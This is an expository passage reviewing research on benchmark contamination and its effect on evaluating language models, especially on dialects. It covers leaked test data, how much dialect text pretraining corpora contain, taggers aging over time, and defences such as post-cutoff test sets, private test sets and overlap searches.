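Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first removed the translation test examples that were already in their training data, about 10% of the total, then put test sentences back in various forms. Adding source sentences paired with their reference translations raised BLEU by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. Adding only the source sentences (the inputs) or only the translations (the labels) had small and inconsistent effects.

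Leaked translations are also good training material, so part of the gain could have come from the models getting better at translation. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the same models on the following year's test sets, which had not leaked. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked sets, so most of it did not carry over to new sentences.

In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) tested BERT and GPT-2 on 25 classification tasks after extra pretraining on up to 500 unlabelled texts, either the test texts themselves or others from the same source. The other texts raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points over no extra pretraining. Using the test texts instead changed that average by less than half a point in either direction. *CoreEval* (2025) also found that leaked text without labels did not inflate the scores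 of eight open models. Exposure in pretraining is therefore less of a concern for a team that labels public dialect text itself than for one that downloads a labelled benchmark, at least for classification.

### An audit and a deliberate leak

Tabula-8B is a language model trained on about 4 million tables to predict one column from the others. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) searched the training corpus for test items from the datasets on which the model scored best. In one dataset, the model uses details such as a woman's age and number of children to predict whether she is in the labour force. All 753 test rows were in the corpus with their answers, so the model's 99.6% accuracy is no evidence of generalisation.

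In another dataset, the task is to give the day of the week of a workout from its date. Gorla and Puduppully found none of the dataset's rows in the corpus. But when they searched for one of its dates, 30 November 2021, together with the word "Tuesday", they found 844 records in unrelated tables, so the model could have memorised the answer without being trained on the test itself.

Finding a test item in the corpus does not show how much the model gained from it, but Gorla and Puduppully offer some indirect evidence. They compared Tabula-8B with a model that had not trained on the corpus of tables. Tabula-8B scored 17.9 points higher on 12 financial datasets, a type for which they had found leaked answers. The two models scored about the same on 14 other datasets with the same answer format.

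In *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues measured the effect more directly by deliberately leaking benchmark data to a language model. The task was to predict which films or books a user would like. They trained an adapter for the model on a tenth of the benchmark data, built a recommender on the result and compared it with one built on the untouched model. AUC rose from about 0.74 to 0.96 on pairs of users and films from the leaked data, a relative gain of 29.3%, but only from about 0.74 to 0.76 on unseen pairs, a gain of 2.6%. Both groups started at nearly the same score, so the seen pairs were not simply easier.

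Exposure can also change how systems rank. With leaked data from the book benchmark and six other domains mixed, BinLLM's score on the book benchmark fell from 0.82 to 0.75, while PersonPrompt's rose from 0.72 to 0.77. Leaked data from the other domains alone lowered three systems' scores on the film benchmark by 12% to 26%.

These studies did not test dialects, and there is no reason to expect gains of the same size when a tagger has seen some Bavarian sentences. Their methods still apply to dialect evaluation. An evaluator can search an open corpus for labelled test items and score seen and unseen items separately. Leaked labels can also distort comparisons between standard language and dialect. Standard-language benchmarks tend to be older and more widely copied than dialect ones. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on standard text and 70% on dialect, and leaked labels add 10 points to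 the standard score only, the measured drop is 20 points instead of 10. If only the dialect set leaked, the measured drop would shrink and could disappear.

Comparing seen with unseen items can also miss exposure. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed the exposure. Accuracy on a different reasoning benchmark did not rise, which suggests that the model learned something specific to MuSR. This second benchmark is a weak control, however, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on it before and after training. A model that has seen part of a dialect benchmark may likewise learn its topics and labelling habits, and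 do better on the rest without knowing the dialect any better.

### How much dialect is in the pretraining data

If a dialect is almost absent from the pretraining data, a held-out dialect test still mostly measures generalisation to unseen text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated the amount of African American Language in 12 open pretraining corpora. Their classifier labelled 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama, 0.07% in C4 and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2 as African American Language. The C4 share is still about 280,000 documents.

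Filters can further reduce the share of dialect text in pretraining data. C4 leaves out every page that contains a word from a block list. Counts from Deas and colleagues for C4 with and without the list suggest that the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American Language.

These estimates are rough because the classifier is often wrong. Three native speakers judged a sample of the C4 texts and found features of the dialect in 45% of those to which the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

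A model can also get better at a dialect by training on more of the standard language. Srivastava and Chiang gave Llama 2 extra pretraining on ordinary web text, which contained dialect only by accident. The average dialect score rose in eight of nine tasks, for example from 70.4 to 74.1 on Italian intents and from 54.5 to 59.1 on Arabic sentiment. It stayed at 42.7 on German names. Two base models may therefore differ on a dialect test because of how much German or Arabic each was trained on.

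Leaks may matter less for varieties that are rare in a model's pretraining data. Kocyigit and colleagues also leaked test sentences in Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, which were nearly absent from theirs, and measured no effect. It is unclear whether this holds for dialects, since a model pretrained on German can probably use a leaked Bavarian sentence to some extent.

### Name taggers after 24 years

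Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, tested whether recent pretraining text keeps a model from going out of date. CoNLL 2003 consists of Reuters articles from 1996 and 1997, and most of its test articles date from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter labelled a new test set of the same size from Reuters articles of 5 to 7 December 2020. While labelling it, they relabelled articles from the old test set without looking for differences from the original labels, and matched those labels with an F1 of 95.5. Differences in how the two test sets were labelled should therefore be small. None of the models was pretrained on text from the period of the new articles.

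Among more than 20 taggers trained on the old training set, Stanford NER had a 13% relative drop in F1 from the 1996 test to the 2020 test, and BERT-large had a 2% drop. RoBERTa-large and the largest T5 model gained slightly.

Liu and Ritter found no sign that such drops came from overfitting to a much-used test set, a problem Gorman and Bedrick had suspected in part-of-speech tagging. Across the models, each extra point on the old test went with 2.7 extra points on the new one, whereas overfitting would have made the gains on the new test smaller.

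To isolate the effect of the pretraining text's age, researchers pretrained new versions of three older models on a billion words of news from 2016–2019. The originals had been pretrained mostly on news from 2007–2011.

| Model | Pretraining news | F1, 1996 articles | F1, 2020 articles | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Older | 92.4 | 87.1 | −5.7% |
| ELMo | Newer | 92.1 | 90.8 | −1.4% |
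| Flair | Older | 92.5 | 87.3 | −5.6% |
| Flair | Newer | 90.9 | 88.5 | −2.7% |
| Pooled Flair | Older | 93.2 | 88.8 | −4.7% |
| Pooled Flair | Newer | 93.0 | 89.7 | −3.5% |

Pretraining on newer text raised all three models' scores on the 2020 articles, ELMo's by almost four points. For Flair, though, more than half of the narrowing in the gap between old and 2020 articles came from a lower score on the old ones. All three models still lost some accuracy on the 2020 articles, so pretraining on recent text reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it.

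The evidence from RoBERTa is weaker. Liu and Ritter continued its pretraining on news from a single year, for each year from 2007 to 2019, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the year and the change in F1. With 13 yearly versions, that is borderline statistically significant. RoBERTa's original pretraining data also included news from as late as 2019, so even the "2007" version had been trained on text containing recent names.

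Pretraining text has to be the right kind as well as recent. SciBERT lost 9% even though its pretraining corpus of scientific papers dates from 2019. Larger models also mostly lost less than smaller ones of the same family.

The 1996 labels are therefore still useful if the base model was pretrained on recent news. The taggers whose performance dropped least had been pretrained on text from just before the test period, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to find names in 2020 news from 1996 news alone.

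### Large language models on dialect tasks

In *Testing the Boundaries of LLMs*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2025) compared fine-tuned and prompted models on dialects. They fine-tuned two smaller multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on labelled data, and gave GPT-4 and the open model Aya-101 only instructions and a few examples, usually three. They reported accuracy for sentiment and F1 for the other tasks.

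| Task | mBERT | XLM-R | GPT-4 | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (multiple choice) | 39.4 | 40.3 | 80.8 | 71.7 |
| Topics | 75.3 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 79.2 |
| Inference | 58.4 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 63.6 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 52.5 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 15.9 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 69.2 | 67.2 | 53.8 | 73.1 |
| Sentiment (Arabic only) | 78.8 | 80.1 | 69.1 | 65.8 |
| Identifying the dialect | 65.7 | 59.3 | 27.9 | 16.4 |

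According to parts of the paper's text, GPT-4 did worse than the fine-tuned models on tagging, but the printed scores are higher for GPT-4. Some of the low scores have little to do with dialect, because GPT-4 often added extra words to the answers it took from a passage and Aya-101 often failed to produce tags in the required format. The fine-tuned models trained on labelled dialect examples for sentiment and dialect identification, but only on English for inference and tagging, so their advantages differed by task.

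GPT-4's training data are secret, and Faisal and Anastasopoulos note that the model may have been trained on some of the labelled datasets. This makes its lead on topics harder to interpret than its poor score on dialect identification, because exposure to the datasets could partly explain the lead but would normally have raised the dialect score. Exposure could also partly explain GPT-4's small drops between domains in Calderon and colleagues' few-shot tests.

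Language models also struggled with dialects in studies published in 2026. In *INDIC DIALECT*, every fine-tuned model identified Indian dialects better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were given no examples. The best fine-tuned model had been pretrained specifically on Indian languages. *DialectLLM* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.70 and Qwen3-8B about 0.33 on its benchmark of English dialects. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, open models of various sizes struggled to understand words from the dialect of Mainz and failed to produce correct ones. The models have had little written text in such dialects to learn from. The commercial models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for those of late 2026.

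### Text from after the training cutoff

The simplest defence is to test on text that did not exist when the training data was collected. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses only biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest cutoff that developers report for its eight models. Because a paper can appear as a preprint before its publication date, *BioStudyBench* traces each one to its earliest public version, and it excludes 95 candidates on these grounds. It also rejects the easier method of telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date, because models use the later knowledge anyway.

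Test sets of this kind are often small. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has 23,777 puzzles, but only 254 date from May 2026 or later, and its evaluation uses 56 of those. At an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error on 56 puzzles is 13 percentage points. Three of the nine models tested have training cutoffs in June 2026, so they may have seen some of these puzzles in training. Even for the other six, a lower score on the recent puzzles might only mean that puzzles have become harder.

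The protection from using recent test text is also temporary. Liu and Ritter's articles were new to every model they tested, but the labelled set has been public for years, so a current model may have trained on it. A late date rules out only earlier exposure to the test text and its labels, so a model tested on a Bavarian tweet from last week may still have trained on thousands of older ones.

### Private test sets

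An evaluator can instead keep the test set off the web. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways a model can get the answers and argue that a private test set blocks only one, the presence of the test items in the training data. It does not help if the documents behind the items are public, if the training data reveal an outcome the model is supposed to predict, if new items follow a familiar pattern, or if the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

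The scheme is useful as a checklist but hard to apply consistently. When two outsiders used it to code 29 documents, their median agreement (kappa) was only 0.21.

Private labels on Bavarian Wikipedia articles would illustrate the first gap. The model may have been pretrained on the articles even though the labels were never public. Dubey's results suggest that this should matter little for a classification task. It could matter a great deal for a question about a fact in the article, because the text itself contains the answer.

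### Overlap searches

When the training corpus is open, an evaluator can search it for word sequences from the test set, but the result depends on the length of the sequences. *HRM-Text* (2026) checked a one-billion-parameter model for signs that overlap had raised its scores. On DROP, a reading test, the effect was statistically significant when the search used 13-token matches but not when it used 20-token matches.

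Such searches mostly miss paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, and used a language model to judge the candidates. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. They then checked how many of these paraphrases the standard filters would have removed.

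| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-token match (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Rewriting a public benchmark into dialect produces this kind of near-copy. If the rules change one word in five at random, the probability that a run of 13 words stays intact is 0.8¹³, or about 5%. A search for 13-word matches could therefore find almost no overlap even if the model had memorised the original benchmark with its labels. Such a search can't match a six-word command to a digital assistant, because the command is too short.

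When a model's training data is secret, evaluators need indirect ways to check whether it included the test set. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on an English treebank with and without the test set. Including the test set raised the labelled attachment score from 93.2 to 97.1, and the paper concludes that the model had probably not seen it in earlier training. The inference is weak, because a model that had seen the sentences once in pretraining could still improve when fine-tuned on them.
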